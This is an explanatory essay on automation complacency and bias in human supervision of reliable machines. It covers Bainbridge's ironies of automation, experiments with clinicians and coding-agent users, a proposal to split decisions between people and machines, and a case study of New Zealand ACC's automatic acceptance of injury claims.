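# Dividing decisions between people and machines to prevent automation complacency

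## Why people stop checking reliable machines

In many chemical plants, a computer keeps temperatures and pressures within their limits while a human operator watches the screens in case it fails. Because it seldom fails, the operator may go weeks with nothing to correct. People with so little to correct tend to check less and less, so when the computer does go wrong, they notice late or not at all. Pilots using autopilot, doctors reading scans with diagnostic software, and programmers whose code now comes from an AI agent are in much the same position.

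The tendency of people overseeing a reliable automated system to become complacent, over-reliant or too deferential is called the control problem. Psychologists were writing about it by 1980, with autopilots and industrial controllers in mind. AI safety researchers use the same term for a different problem, keeping a powerful AI under human control.

Making a machine more reliable can make complacency worse. People stay alert when a tool fails every hour, but not when it fails once a year. At some very high level of reliability, this stops mattering, and few drivers feel any need to supervise their automatic gearbox. The problem is with machines that are reliable enough for people to trust but still need supervision.

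### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from the flight deck. It argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will automate every task they can, leaving the operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, these tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it breaks down. People are bad at monitoring for long periods, and doing so makes them worse at taking over. So the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on its operator when the operator is least prepared.

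There are four difficulties inside this argument, which concern the operator's capacity, attention, skill and attitude.

Plants install computers to make decisions faster than a person can and to take more variables into account. The operator therefore can't check the computer's working in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It's hard to see how that check helps if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job in the first place. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". High-speed financial trading is probably the clearest modern example, since a faulty program can make many more trades while its supervisor works out what is wrong.

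Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't check an alarm that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators write the readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

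Operators lose skills and knowledge they don't use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. After long enough as a monitor, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and will also forget how the plant behaves. Monitors also don't build up short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly in an emergency hasn't had that time, and the emergency probably calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

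The remaining reason is attitude, which later researchers discussed much more than Bainbridge did. An operator who has seen the system get it right a thousand times comes to believe it will get it right again, and stops looking. Unlike an operator whose attention has run out, this one could look but sees no reason to. Operators don't always come to trust the system, though. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connected this with how important skill is to the people who have it. A monitoring job is very boring but very responsible, and it gives operators no chance to develop the abilities that the responsibility requires.

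These four problems make each other worse. A person who can't follow the machine's reasoning has more cause to trust its results without checking them, and a person who doesn't check them gets no practice. But a fix for one problem may not help with another. An hour of manual control on each shift, the sort of thing Bainbridge suggested, would keep an operator in practice but wouldn't make the computer's decisions any easier to check.

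Bainbridge also doubted two remedies that people still propose. Engineers had long used a Fitts list to give the machine and the person the tasks each does best. She thought this was no longer enough because it ignores how the two work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated. If automation takes away the easy parts of a job, the hard parts can get harder. The second remedy was to keep operators awake by giving them more events to respond to. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

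### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers distinguish between two behaviours, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because the user assumes it's working. Automation bias is following an automated output while ignoring other evidence, including what the user can see directly. Suppose the pressure in a tank is climbing but the computer reports that all is normal. A complacent operator doesn't look at the gauge, while an operator with automation bias sees the needle in the red but believes the computer anyway.

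The second behaviour produces two kinds of error. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a user acts on bad advice from the machine, and an error of omission when a user fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Omissions are harder to attribute to one behaviour or the other, because an operator who misses a fault that the machine also missed may have ignored the evidence or never looked for it.

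Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Teams show automation bias too, so adding a second person is less of a safeguard than one might expect. One likely reason is that people put in less effort when they share a task, and they seem to treat a machine as a colleague who is covering for them.

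For job design, the most important finding in Parasuraman and Manzey's review is that people become complacent when they have several things to do at once, and the work they do by hand draws their attention away from the machine.

If people can't watch a quiet screen for more than half an hour, giving them other work can relieve their boredom without keeping their attention on the screen. For example, a plant's managers might ask the operator to plan tomorrow's production while the computer runs today's. She would no longer be bored, but she would attend to the plan instead of the computer. The plan has a deadline and visibly needs her, while the computer has been fine for months and doesn't seem to need her. On almost every day this is a sensible use of her attention, which is part of why the habit is so hard to break.

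Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance is a reason to give people other work, but the 2010 review's finding is a reason to think that this work will draw their attention away from the machine. Both can be true, and on this evidence I think other work can't make people monitor better. It can only help where the automated part is safe to leave unwatched, or where it errs often enough that its users never come to trust it blindly. The main remedies for the control problem rely on one of those conditions.

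Removing people's other tasks is no cure either. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) draws on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task. How hard it is to verify the machine's answer seems to be what matters in those cases. When checking takes a lot of mental effort, people skip it, even if they have nothing else to do.

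### The pattern with current AI tools

Most of the research behind the 2010 review concerned older kinds of automation. On the whole, people don't seem to treat AI differently, despite the publicity its mistakes get. Romeo and Conti gathered 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They found that experience in the relevant profession was the best protection against automation bias, but only a partial one. In one of the studies, by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians interpreted heart traces. When the automatic diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among the cardiology fellows and from about 86% to 27% among the rest.

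Dratsch and colleagues found something similar with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the readers would come to trust them, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures to hospitals, because the experiment used no real AI system. The radiologists followed the suggestions even though 12 wrong out of 40 is too many for a reliable tool. Ten correct suggestions at the start may have been enough to make them trust it, or they may have had no quick way to find out that it was wrong.

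Effort and attitude also affect checking in less specialised work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The evidence is mixed. Three of the studies that Romeo and Conti collected found no general automation bias, and instead found or emphasized people's tendency to take advice that fits what they already believe. The most common test in this research is to show someone a wrong recommendation and see whether they agree with it. This is a good test of automation bias but a much weaker test of complacency, which builds up over months of a machine working properly. Romeo and Conti treat the two terms as interchangeable.

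Studies of AI agents come closer to the situation of Bainbridge's operator, because the agent does the whole task and the person looks over the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described the control problem by saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

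The researchers then gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each, which they did using a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had an error that the checks didn't catch, so the participants had to find it by reading the code or running their own tests. The researchers had told them in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

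Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors that had a usable result. They mostly didn't realize they were missing the others. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents didn't help, which fits the older finding that practice with a machine doesn't keep people from trusting it too much.

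Feedback may help people fix errors more than practice does. Halfway through the tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden errors, up from 28% in the first half, though their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the tasks.

The experiment has an obvious weakness as a test of the control problem. The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so nobody had the chance to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. The results do give a hint about how fast vigilance wears off. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the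 difference held up when the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

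## The proposal to divide a decision between person and machine

If people stop watching reliable machines even after training, designers can try to arrange the work so that nobody has to watch. In 2019, four researchers proposed a way to do this for high-stakes decisions. They thought nothing could directly remove the control problem, so designers would have to accept it and work around it. They saw three ways to do so.

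An organisation can use less reliable automation, meaning a tool that errs often enough that its users don't come to trust it blindly. It can use task decomposition, which means breaking a decision into parts, automating some of them and leaving a person with real work on the others. Or it can keep the machine out of use until it reaches the better-than-human threshold, where it is so much more reliable than a proficient expert that leaving it unwatched is safe.

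The researchers' main recommendation is that organisations combine these. They argue that task decomposition works only if the automated part performs better than a human.

### Why a small automated part still has to be very reliable

The decision to let a traveller into a country has several parts, including checking the passport, clearing goods through customs and looking for drugs. SmartGate, a system of electronic passport gates, checks passports without an officer, while customs officials and sniffer dogs handle the parts that nobody has managed to automate. If the whole decision, D, has four parts, an officer might handle customs (d0), drugs (d1) and a short interview about the visit (d2), while a gate checks the passport (d3).

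This officer's other work competes with the gate for her attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under those conditions. Being busy and already thinking about the traveller may therefore not make her a better supervisor than someone who watches a screen all day. If the gate is right about 99 passports in 100, she'll probably stop looking at its results and get on with the bags. The four researchers concluded that the machine's share of the decision doesn't necessarily matter, since people can come to trust a machine that does a quarter of the job as easily as one that does all of it.

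They acknowledged that large, complicated systems probably cause more trouble than small ones, because people find it hard to judge what a large system can do and tend to overestimate it. People's trust in a small device, such as automatic headlights, is usually justified.

So the officer can safely ignore d3 only if the gate has reached the better-than-human threshold. Otherwise, someone has to watch the gate, and the control problem returns. A second officer at the gate wouldn't help, because she would have nothing to do except monitor, like Bainbridge's operator.

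Dividing a decision into smaller tasks is still useful because it makes the threshold easier to reach. It would be very hard to build software that reliably decides who should enter a country, but much easier to build one that compares a face with a passport photograph. The more finely designers divide a decision, the more likely they are to find parts that a machine can do almost perfectly.

A drawback of dividing a decision more finely is that an error rate acceptable for one unwatched part may be too high for ten. Suppose a decision is right only if every part is right, and machines do ten of the parts with an error rate of 0.1% each. If the errors are independent, about 1% of decisions will contain at least one error, and nobody is looking for these errors.

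### What "better than human" means

The researchers treated "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard. The two are more or less the same for an automatic gearbox, but the researchers also mentioned software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. They wrote that if the gap between such systems and trained professionals grew any wider, it presumably wouldn't matter much if people simply followed the software.

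This software was more accurate than the experts but still wrong about one case in four. A person who is less accurate overall can still be right about some of the cases that the machine gets wrong. For example, a lawyer may know that a justice has changed her views since the software's data ended, but a lawyer who has got used to following the software won't use that knowledge. For high-stakes decisions, the stricter standard seems safer. It requires the machine's errors to be so rare or so mild that the organisation could accept all of them uncorrected.

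Somebody also has to test whether a machine meets the standard, which takes many cases. To be 95% confident that a machine is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, an organisation needs about 3,000 test cases without an error, and they have to resemble the cases the machine will handle in use. People can easily assume that someone else has done this testing. In Washington, DC, an automated decision system stayed in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, attributed this to a long-held assumption that the system had passed rigorous validation. Task decomposition could make this mistake more likely, because the people working alongside the machine have no reason to look at its part.

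### When the tool is less reliable

Now suppose the gate gets one passport in ten wrong. The officer sees it fail every day, so she doesn't trust it. She must decide d3 herself, using the gate's result as one more piece of evidence, which gives her four parts to decide instead of three.

In complementary allocation, the person and the machine do different parts of a decision, and neither has to check the other's work. In supplementary use, both work on the same part. The researchers compared the machine in supplementary use to an expert witness, who helps a judge decide on a sentence but doesn't decide it for her.

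Supplementary use saves the officer little work, so there must be another reason to install the gate. The researchers thought a poor tool could still be worth having if it used information that people don't have, or reached its answer in a way that they can't. Their main example was the risk score, which uses a very large set of records to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. At the border, a gate with mediocre face recognition might be useful if it did something no officer could, such as comparing each traveller with millions of earlier photographs to find people travelling under several names.

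But engineers improve their tools. Over a few years, they might cut the gate's error rate from 10% to 5% and then to 1%. The officer's instructions wouldn't change, and she would still be responsible for d3, but at some point she would begin to accept whatever result the gate gave. The researchers worried that the control problem could return in this way, so gradually that nobody noticed, and well before the tool was good enough to leave alone. An organisation could ask officers to reach their own view before looking at the gate's result, but the researchers pointed out that this comes close to telling people not to use the tool.

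People may not distrust poor tools. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment often followed the suggestions, although many were wrong. An organisation that relies on people's distrust would need to check that they distrust the tool, for example with catch trials, which are planted errors or targets that test whether the person is still paying attention.

### Whether a worse tool can leave fewer errors

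If people check a poor tool more carefully, it could in principle leave fewer errors than a good one. Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, and c the share of those errors that the person catches. The share of cases with an uncaught machine error is then

residual errors = e(1 − c).

As an illustration, a machine with an error rate of 1% makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If its complacent supervisor catches 30% of them, 70 remain. A machine with an error rate of 10% makes 1,000 errors in the same number of cases, and if its more alert supervisor catches 80% of them, 200 remain. More errors remain with the second machine because it makes ten times as many, even though its supervisor catches them at more than twice the rate.

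To leave fewer than 70 errors, the user of the worse machine would have to catch more than 930 of the 1,000, so c would have to be above 93%. That would be difficult. Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, whose agent was often wrong, fixed only 57% of the hidden errors.

People also overrule machines that are right. If w is the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly changes, the total share of wrong decisions becomes

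e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Someone who distrusts a tool will probably catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers. Suppose w is 0.1% for the reliable tool and 2% for the less reliable one.

| In 10,000 cases (illustrative) | Reliable tool | Less reliable tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors the machine makes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the person misses | 70 | 200 |
| Correct outputs the person wrongly changes | about 10 | 180 |
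| Wrong decisions at the end | about 80 | 380 |

On these assumptions, the less reliable tool would do worse even if its user caught every error, because the 180 wrong overrides alone exceed the more reliable tool's total.

The same formula makes the better-than-human threshold more precise. As a share of all decisions, a supervisor corrects ec and spoils (1 − e)w. With the reliable tool, she fixes 30 cases and spoils about 10, so she prevents about 20 wrong decisions in 10,000. If she wrongly changed 0.3% of the correct outputs instead of 0.1%, she would spoil about as many cases as she fixed. There would then be no point in having her watch, though the machine would still make 100 errors. A machine should be left unwatched only if a supervisor would not improve the results and the organisation can accept the machine's errors.

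Error counts leave out how much harm each error does. A reliable machine may fail mainly in situations that its designers didn't foresee, and these may also be the most dangerous. Leaving wrong overrides aside, the worse tool would do less total harm if each of the 70 errors left with the reliable tool did more than about three times as much harm as each of the 200 left with the worse one. This is possible in aviation, where one missed failure can destroy an aircraft. But someone would have to show it for a particular machine, and it isn't a general reason to prefer worse tools.

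The choice also depends on how experts would perform without a machine. An expert who got 3% of cases wrong working alone would make 300 errors in 10,000 cases. That's fewer than the less reliable tool and its user make together, but almost four times as many as the reliable tool and its complacent supervisor. Complacency reduces the benefit of a good machine but doesn't necessarily make it worse than no machine. The researchers' advice to keep a mostly reliable machine out of use is therefore strongest where experts already make very few errors or where the machine's errors are unusually harmful.

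### Splitting by step and splitting by case

People and machines can divide decisions by step or by case. When they split by step, the person and the machine handle different steps of every case. The border example with d0 to d3 works like this, because every traveller uses the gate and sees the officer. When they split by case, the machine finishes some cases alone and sends the rest to a person. For example, a gate could admit most travellers without an officer and send the others to a desk. The researchers explained their proposal with a decision split by step, but their case study, New Zealand's automatic acceptance of injury claims, splits mostly by case.

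Splitting a decision by step keeps a person in contact with every case. An officer who interviews all travellers knows what an ordinary traveller is like, and she may notice something odd that the gate wasn't designed to detect. But the organisation still needs enough officers to interview everyone.

Splitting by case can save much more labour, but nobody sees the cases that the machine finishes, so c is zero for them. The machine also has to decide which cases it can handle, and that decision has to be as reliable as its other unwatched decisions. If a gate admits 8,000 of 10,000 travellers on its own and is wrong about 0.1% of them, it wrongly admits eight people. The officers at the desk won't find those eight, however alert they are, because they only see the other 2,000 travellers.

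The officers' work also changes. They now meet only the 2,000 travellers whom the gate didn't admit, so they may start to treat being sent to the desk as evidence of wrongdoing. That would be a form of automation bias, even though the gate was only meant to pass on cases it couldn't settle.

In either arrangement, the person's part may turn out to be a formality. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for this, based on the theory of computation. It models the process as a program that sometimes pauses to ask a person a question. The question counts as a real query if the person's answer can change which results are possible, apart from simply stopping the program. By this test, the officer's interview is a formality if it can't affect whether the traveller gets in.

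Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries. In trivial monitoring there are none, and the person can only let the machine continue or stop it, as when a route planner presents a single route for the driver to accept or refuse. In endpoint action there is one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result, as when the planner presents several routes and the driver chooses one. In involved interaction there are several, perhaps without any fixed limit, as when the driver and the planner work out the destination, timing and stops together. When a machine sends a person the cases it can't do reliably, Chiodo and colleagues count this as endpoint action or trivial monitoring, depending on what the person can do with the case.

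Chiodo and colleagues think that trivial monitoring may be particularly prone to automation bias and fatigue, and that the person may lack the courage to stop the process. This supports the 2019 proposal's main aim of giving people decisions of their own. But they also think that the arrangements that rely most on human input have the greatest potential to be safe, whereas the 2019 proposal would keep people out of the machine's part altogether. More interaction makes the reasoning easier to follow but responsibility harder to assign, whereas if the gate does d3 and the officer does everything else, it's usually clear where a mistake happened.

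Designers who give people a real decision also have to put it in a form that people can manage. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a planner could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions or ask her to choose from a list of every possible combination of answers. The information is the same, but the list would have more than a million entries.

### The six design principles

The 2019 researchers set out six principles for designing systems like these:

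- **Division of labour:** it should be clear which parts belong to the person and which to the machine.
- **Complementarity:** each part should go to whichever of them is better suited to it, and people shouldn't interfere with the machine's results.
- **Dynamism:** the person and the machine should be able to hand a part to each other where both can do it safely and this improves performance.
- **Co-evolution:** users should be able to adapt the tool as their needs change, so designers shouldn't fix every detail in advance.
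- **Pragmatism:** new tools should fit existing practices, even old-fashioned ones. People kept their address books for some time after they bought mobile phones.
- **Context-sensitivity:** the other principles will matter more in some settings than in others, and designers have to make trade-offs between them.

Complementarity and dynamism are in tension. Under complementarity, people don't intervene in the machine's part of the decision, and often may not even see its results. This prevents all wrong overrides. Users are more willing to accept an algorithm if they can adjust its output, but their adjustments also tend to introduce errors.

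Dynamism is also well justified, because people who never do a task lose the skill. A driver who switches off cruise control and works the accelerator herself stays in practice. The researchers thought that handing tasks over like this was safe only if the person and the machine were nearly equally good at them, with the machine perhaps slightly better. But a machine has to be considerably better than an expert before anyone leaves it unwatched. Both conditions can be met only where the person and the machine do the task so well that the difference hardly matters, as with holding a car at a steady speed. For the other parts of a decision, designers have to choose between reducing errors now and keeping people able to take over later.

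At the border, this choice would become urgent if the gates broke down after officers had gone two years without checking a passport. The agency could prepare by closing the gates for an hour each week and having officers do all of d3 themselves. If 200 travellers came through in that hour and officers got 3% of passports wrong, they would make about six errors a week. Officers would still never correct a gate's results, and it would always be clear who was responsible for d3.

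The handover itself can go wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control without realising it.

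If people don't see the machine's results, they also need some other way to learn that it has failed. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gradually get worse, as tired people do. Officers know at once when a gate jams. But a gate that has slowly become worse at recognising faces keeps admitting travellers, and under complementary allocation nobody would be checking its results.

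### Objections to dividing up tasks

The Fitts list, which Bainbridge thought was no longer enough, dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. Six of the original list's 11 statements cover what people did better: noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. The other five cover what machines did better: responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at".

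The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that the list compared people with machines when it should have described how they complement each other. He accepted its facts but argued that if engineers describe a person's work in the terms they use for machines, they will eventually be able to build a machine that does it better. "To the extent that man becomes comparable to a machine", he wrote, "we do not really need him any more". The comparison would therefore lead engineers to design people out of the system.

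Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and argued that it was a mistake to ask who does what at all. A machine that takes over a task changes how people do the rest of their work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods also rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They said designers should instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

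Crootof, Kaminski and Price found the same mistake in law. Policymakers worried about an algorithm's weaknesses often require a person to be involved, and more than forty government policies in the United States now call for some kind of human involvement or oversight. Policymakers expect to combine the machine's speed and consistency with the person's flexibility, but a slow person may hold up the machine, or a biased person may make it inconsistent. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap". In their view, a person and a machine working together form a new system with its own problems, and the law should regulate that system as a whole.

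One of their examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Equipment failed, an instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators then took actions that uncovered the core. This looks like human error, but the operators could have been good at their part of the job and still got it wrong, because it depended on information from the machine's part.

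The 2019 proposal avoids the most common form of the trap because it gives a person decisions of her own instead of adding her to make up for the machine's weaknesses. It also doesn't need to assume that people and machines have fixed strengths, because an organisation can measure whether a machine has reached the better-than-human threshold, and measure again later. Fitts's report claimed that nobody had built a machine that could reason from examples, and machine learning has since made that out of date. The researchers' advice that people stick to what they do best, such as communication, symbolic reasoning, empathy and intuition, is weaker because it is a short Fitts list and could become outdated in the same way.

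De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that theories about people and machines working as a team give useful insight but don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular task. A border agency, for example, can't decide whether to buy the gates by asking "How do we make them get along together?"

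De Winter and Dodou also show that the report was more careful than its critics suggest. It warned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also recommended giving people active roles in the system to keep them alert and aware of the situation. These are two of the main ideas behind the 2019 proposal. Fitts lost faith in his list, though, and by 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

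The objection that automation changes the remaining work is harder to answer. The researchers asked designers to leave people with absorbing work and let them practise, but the better-than-human threshold applies only to the automated part. A gate could meet it easily and still make the officer worse at d0, d1 and d2. Before the gates, she may have spent half a minute with each traveller's passport and noticed who was nervous or whose story didn't match the stamps. Nobody would have listed this as one of the parts of the decision, so it would not have been assigned to either the officer or the gate.

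Keeping people away from the machine's part can make this worse. Crootof and colleagues also discuss the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automated flight-control system had a design flaw and didn't pass information to the pilots effectively, and their training materials included too little about the system. By the researchers' standard, it wasn't reliable enough to leave unwatched. But Boeing had misled the regulator about it, so the people who were supposed to apply such a standard lacked the facts they needed.

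Designers can partly answer this objection by testing the whole decision as well as the automated part. A border agency could open the gates at some airports first and compare the number of false passports, undeclared goods and drug couriers caught there, by officers and gates together, with the number caught at other airports. If it tested only the gates, it might report an improvement in passport checks without noticing that its officers were catching fewer couriers.

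## New Zealand's automatic acceptance of injury claims

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is a state insurer that pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, regardless of who was at fault. It receives about two million claims a year, and since September 2018 it has used software to accept most of them without a staff member deciding. The four researchers who made the 2019 proposal thought this system met their design principles.

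Before the change, staff looked at every claim. ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) describes about 69 people in two offices handling some 8,000 claims a day. If an injury had happened outside work and the form was complete, an officer took about 30 seconds to match the claim to a client, code the accident details and decide whether ACC would cover it. Because ACC accepted more than 96% of claims, the job already had something in common with watching a reliable machine.

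### How one claim goes through the system

ACC's *How we assess claims* uses the example of John, who trips while walking his dog and sprains his ankle. His doctor sends ACC a form with the diagnosis, the date and place of the accident, and a short description of what happened.

The software first applies claim-type rules, which use injury codes and keywords to pick out claims that need specialist staff, such as those for accidental deaths, hearing loss, mental injuries and injuries from medical treatment. About 5% of claims are of these kinds. John's isn't, so a statistical model then estimates how likely ACC's staff would be to accept it.

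ACC (2018) explained this "probability of accept" model in a technical summary just before the launch. It is a logistic regression, which ACC and a consultancy built from 12 million anonymised past claims. Each fact about a claim has a weight in a look-up table. The model adds up the weights to get a total, s, and turns it into a probability:

probability of accept = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 4 gives about 98%, and a total of 6 gives about 99.8%. ACC's tests suggested that it would have to set the threshold at 97.7% to accept 90% of diagnoses automatically.

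The diagnosis matters more than all the other facts combined. Those are how long after the accident the claim arrived, where the accident happened, how often ACC accepts claims from that doctor or clinic, whether ACC has recently declined a claim from the same person, the person's age, and any warning words in the description. ACC left out gender and ethnicity. Because the model has little data on very rare diagnoses, ACC set their weight to −1234.5, which makes the probability practically zero and sends the claim to staff.

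The model predicts what staff would decide, which isn't necessarily the right decision. It can be more consistent than staff were, but it would also learn any mistake that most of them made. ACC reduced this problem by training the model on the latest decision about each claim, which reflected any corrections.

Suppose John waited months to see a doctor, and his claim scored just below the threshold. A second model, the complexity model, would then estimate the claim's likely cost from facts such as the diagnosis, the time he needed off work and ACC's payments on his earlier claims. If the estimate was low, the software would accept the claim anyway. If the claim had scored far below the threshold, it would go to staff however low the estimate was.

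The second model isn't there because software judges cheap claims better than people do. ACC accepts them because investigating them would cost more than paying them. If p is the probability that staff would accept a claim, C is the cost of paying it and k is the cost of investigating it, then accepting it unseen makes financial sense when

(1 − p)C < k.

Suppose a claim has a 95% chance of acceptance, and a $30 investigation would always find the right answer. If the claim would cost $200, accepting it without investigation loses $10 on average, so the investigation isn't worth it. If the claim would cost $5,000, the average loss is $250, so someone should investigate it.

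An officer might judge these borderline claims much better than the model does, so only the low cost of the errors justifies this part of the system.

In the last stage, business rules turn the scores into a decision. A form can list up to ten diagnoses, and the model scores each one separately. If any score falls below the threshold, the whole claim goes to staff. In ACC's example, a claim lists a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning. The ankle alone would probably pass, but the poisoning sends both to an officer. John's claim lists only a sprained ankle, so he gets a text message saying that ACC has accepted it.

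### Accept or hold

The system can accept a claim or hold it for staff, but only a person can decline it. If the system wrongly holds John's claim, he waits perhaps a day longer for an answer. If it wrongly accepts his claim, ACC pays for treatment that the law doesn't cover, ultimately at the expense of the people who pay its levies.

This rule is probably the best feature of the design. Most errors in the claims that the software finishes alone go uncorrected, but they all favour the claimant. Errors that could hurt a claimant occur only in the held claims, which an officer decides. If the software also declined the 2% of claims with the lowest scores, about 40,000 people a year could be refused cover without anyone reading their forms.

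ACC also decided not to show its staff the scores. It reasoned that a score helps decide whether to automate a claim but is irrelevant to whether the person deserves cover. Hiding them removes one source of automation bias, though officers still know that the software held the claim. They shouldn't infer much from this, because ACC declines fewer than four claims in 100. If the software holds ten of those 100, most of the ten should still succeed.

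ACC can revoke cover after accepting a claim if it learns that an illness or an older condition caused the symptoms, so a wrong acceptance can still harm a claimant who has come to rely on the payments.

### From 70% to 90%

RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported in *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018) that the system accepted 60% of 33,000 claims in its first week. ACC's October 2019 review, which ACC (2022) released under the Official Information Act, gives a fuller account and concentrates on the 95% of claims that don't need specialist staff.

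ACC first set the threshold so that the software accepted about 70% of these claims. With 40,000 to 50,000 new claims a week, this would have left roughly 13,000 for staff, who struggled to keep up. The automatic decisions had been accurate, so ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks and again early in 2019. The software then accepted 90%, which would have left staff about 4,300 claims a week.

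Before the launch, ACC ran the model on claims from late 2016 and counted the diagnoses that the model would have accepted but ACC had eventually declined. The differences between the results at each threshold give an idea of how the error rate rises when a lower threshold lets the software accept less certain claims.

| Diagnoses, from most to least certain | Accepted by the model | Eventually declined by ACC | Share declined |
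|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First 70% | 89,879 | 132 | 0.15% |
| Next 10% | 12,839 | 86 | 0.67% |
| Next 10% | 12,840 | 191 | 1.49% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 99.85% to 99.65%, because easy cases make up most of the average. But the last group of cases the software took over had ten times the error rate of the first. An organisation that looks only at average accuracy could keep lowering its threshold for a long time before it noticed a problem.

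These figures overstate the model's mistakes. ACC attributed most of the declines to information that arrived later, such as a new diagnosis. An expert reviewed 329 claims of this kind for ACC and judged 119 to be real errors. Another 200 didn't belong in the test, for example because the form lacked a signature, and the other ten deserved acceptance.

ACC moved the threshold again during the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020, when its offices closed and it worried about having enough staff. The share of claims that the software accepted rose to 95%, dropped to 93% after the lockdown and returned to 95% by December. In a review that month, ACC's analysts wrote that the threshold "should not be lowered any further", although they saw interest in sending staff even fewer claims. They thought ACC might instead accept more claims because of their low cost, but warned that more expensive claims would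 then be accepted too.

ACC's decisions about how much to automate therefore depended on its staff's workload as well as the software's reliability. ACC had evidence each time that the error rate was low, but an agency with the same staffing problem and worse software would face the same pressure to automate.

In 2019, about 60% of all claims went from the doctor to acceptance without anyone at ACC handling them, and by the end of 2020 the figure was about 65%. The software accepted about 85 of every 100 claims in 2019, but staff had to work on roughly 25 of those before it could decide on cover. ACC therefore splits most of its decisions by case and about a quarter by step.

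In the first year of automatic acceptance, ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour of receiving them, up from less than 20%. The average time for simple approvals fell only from 14 hours to 12.5, presumably because the slow claims still needed people.

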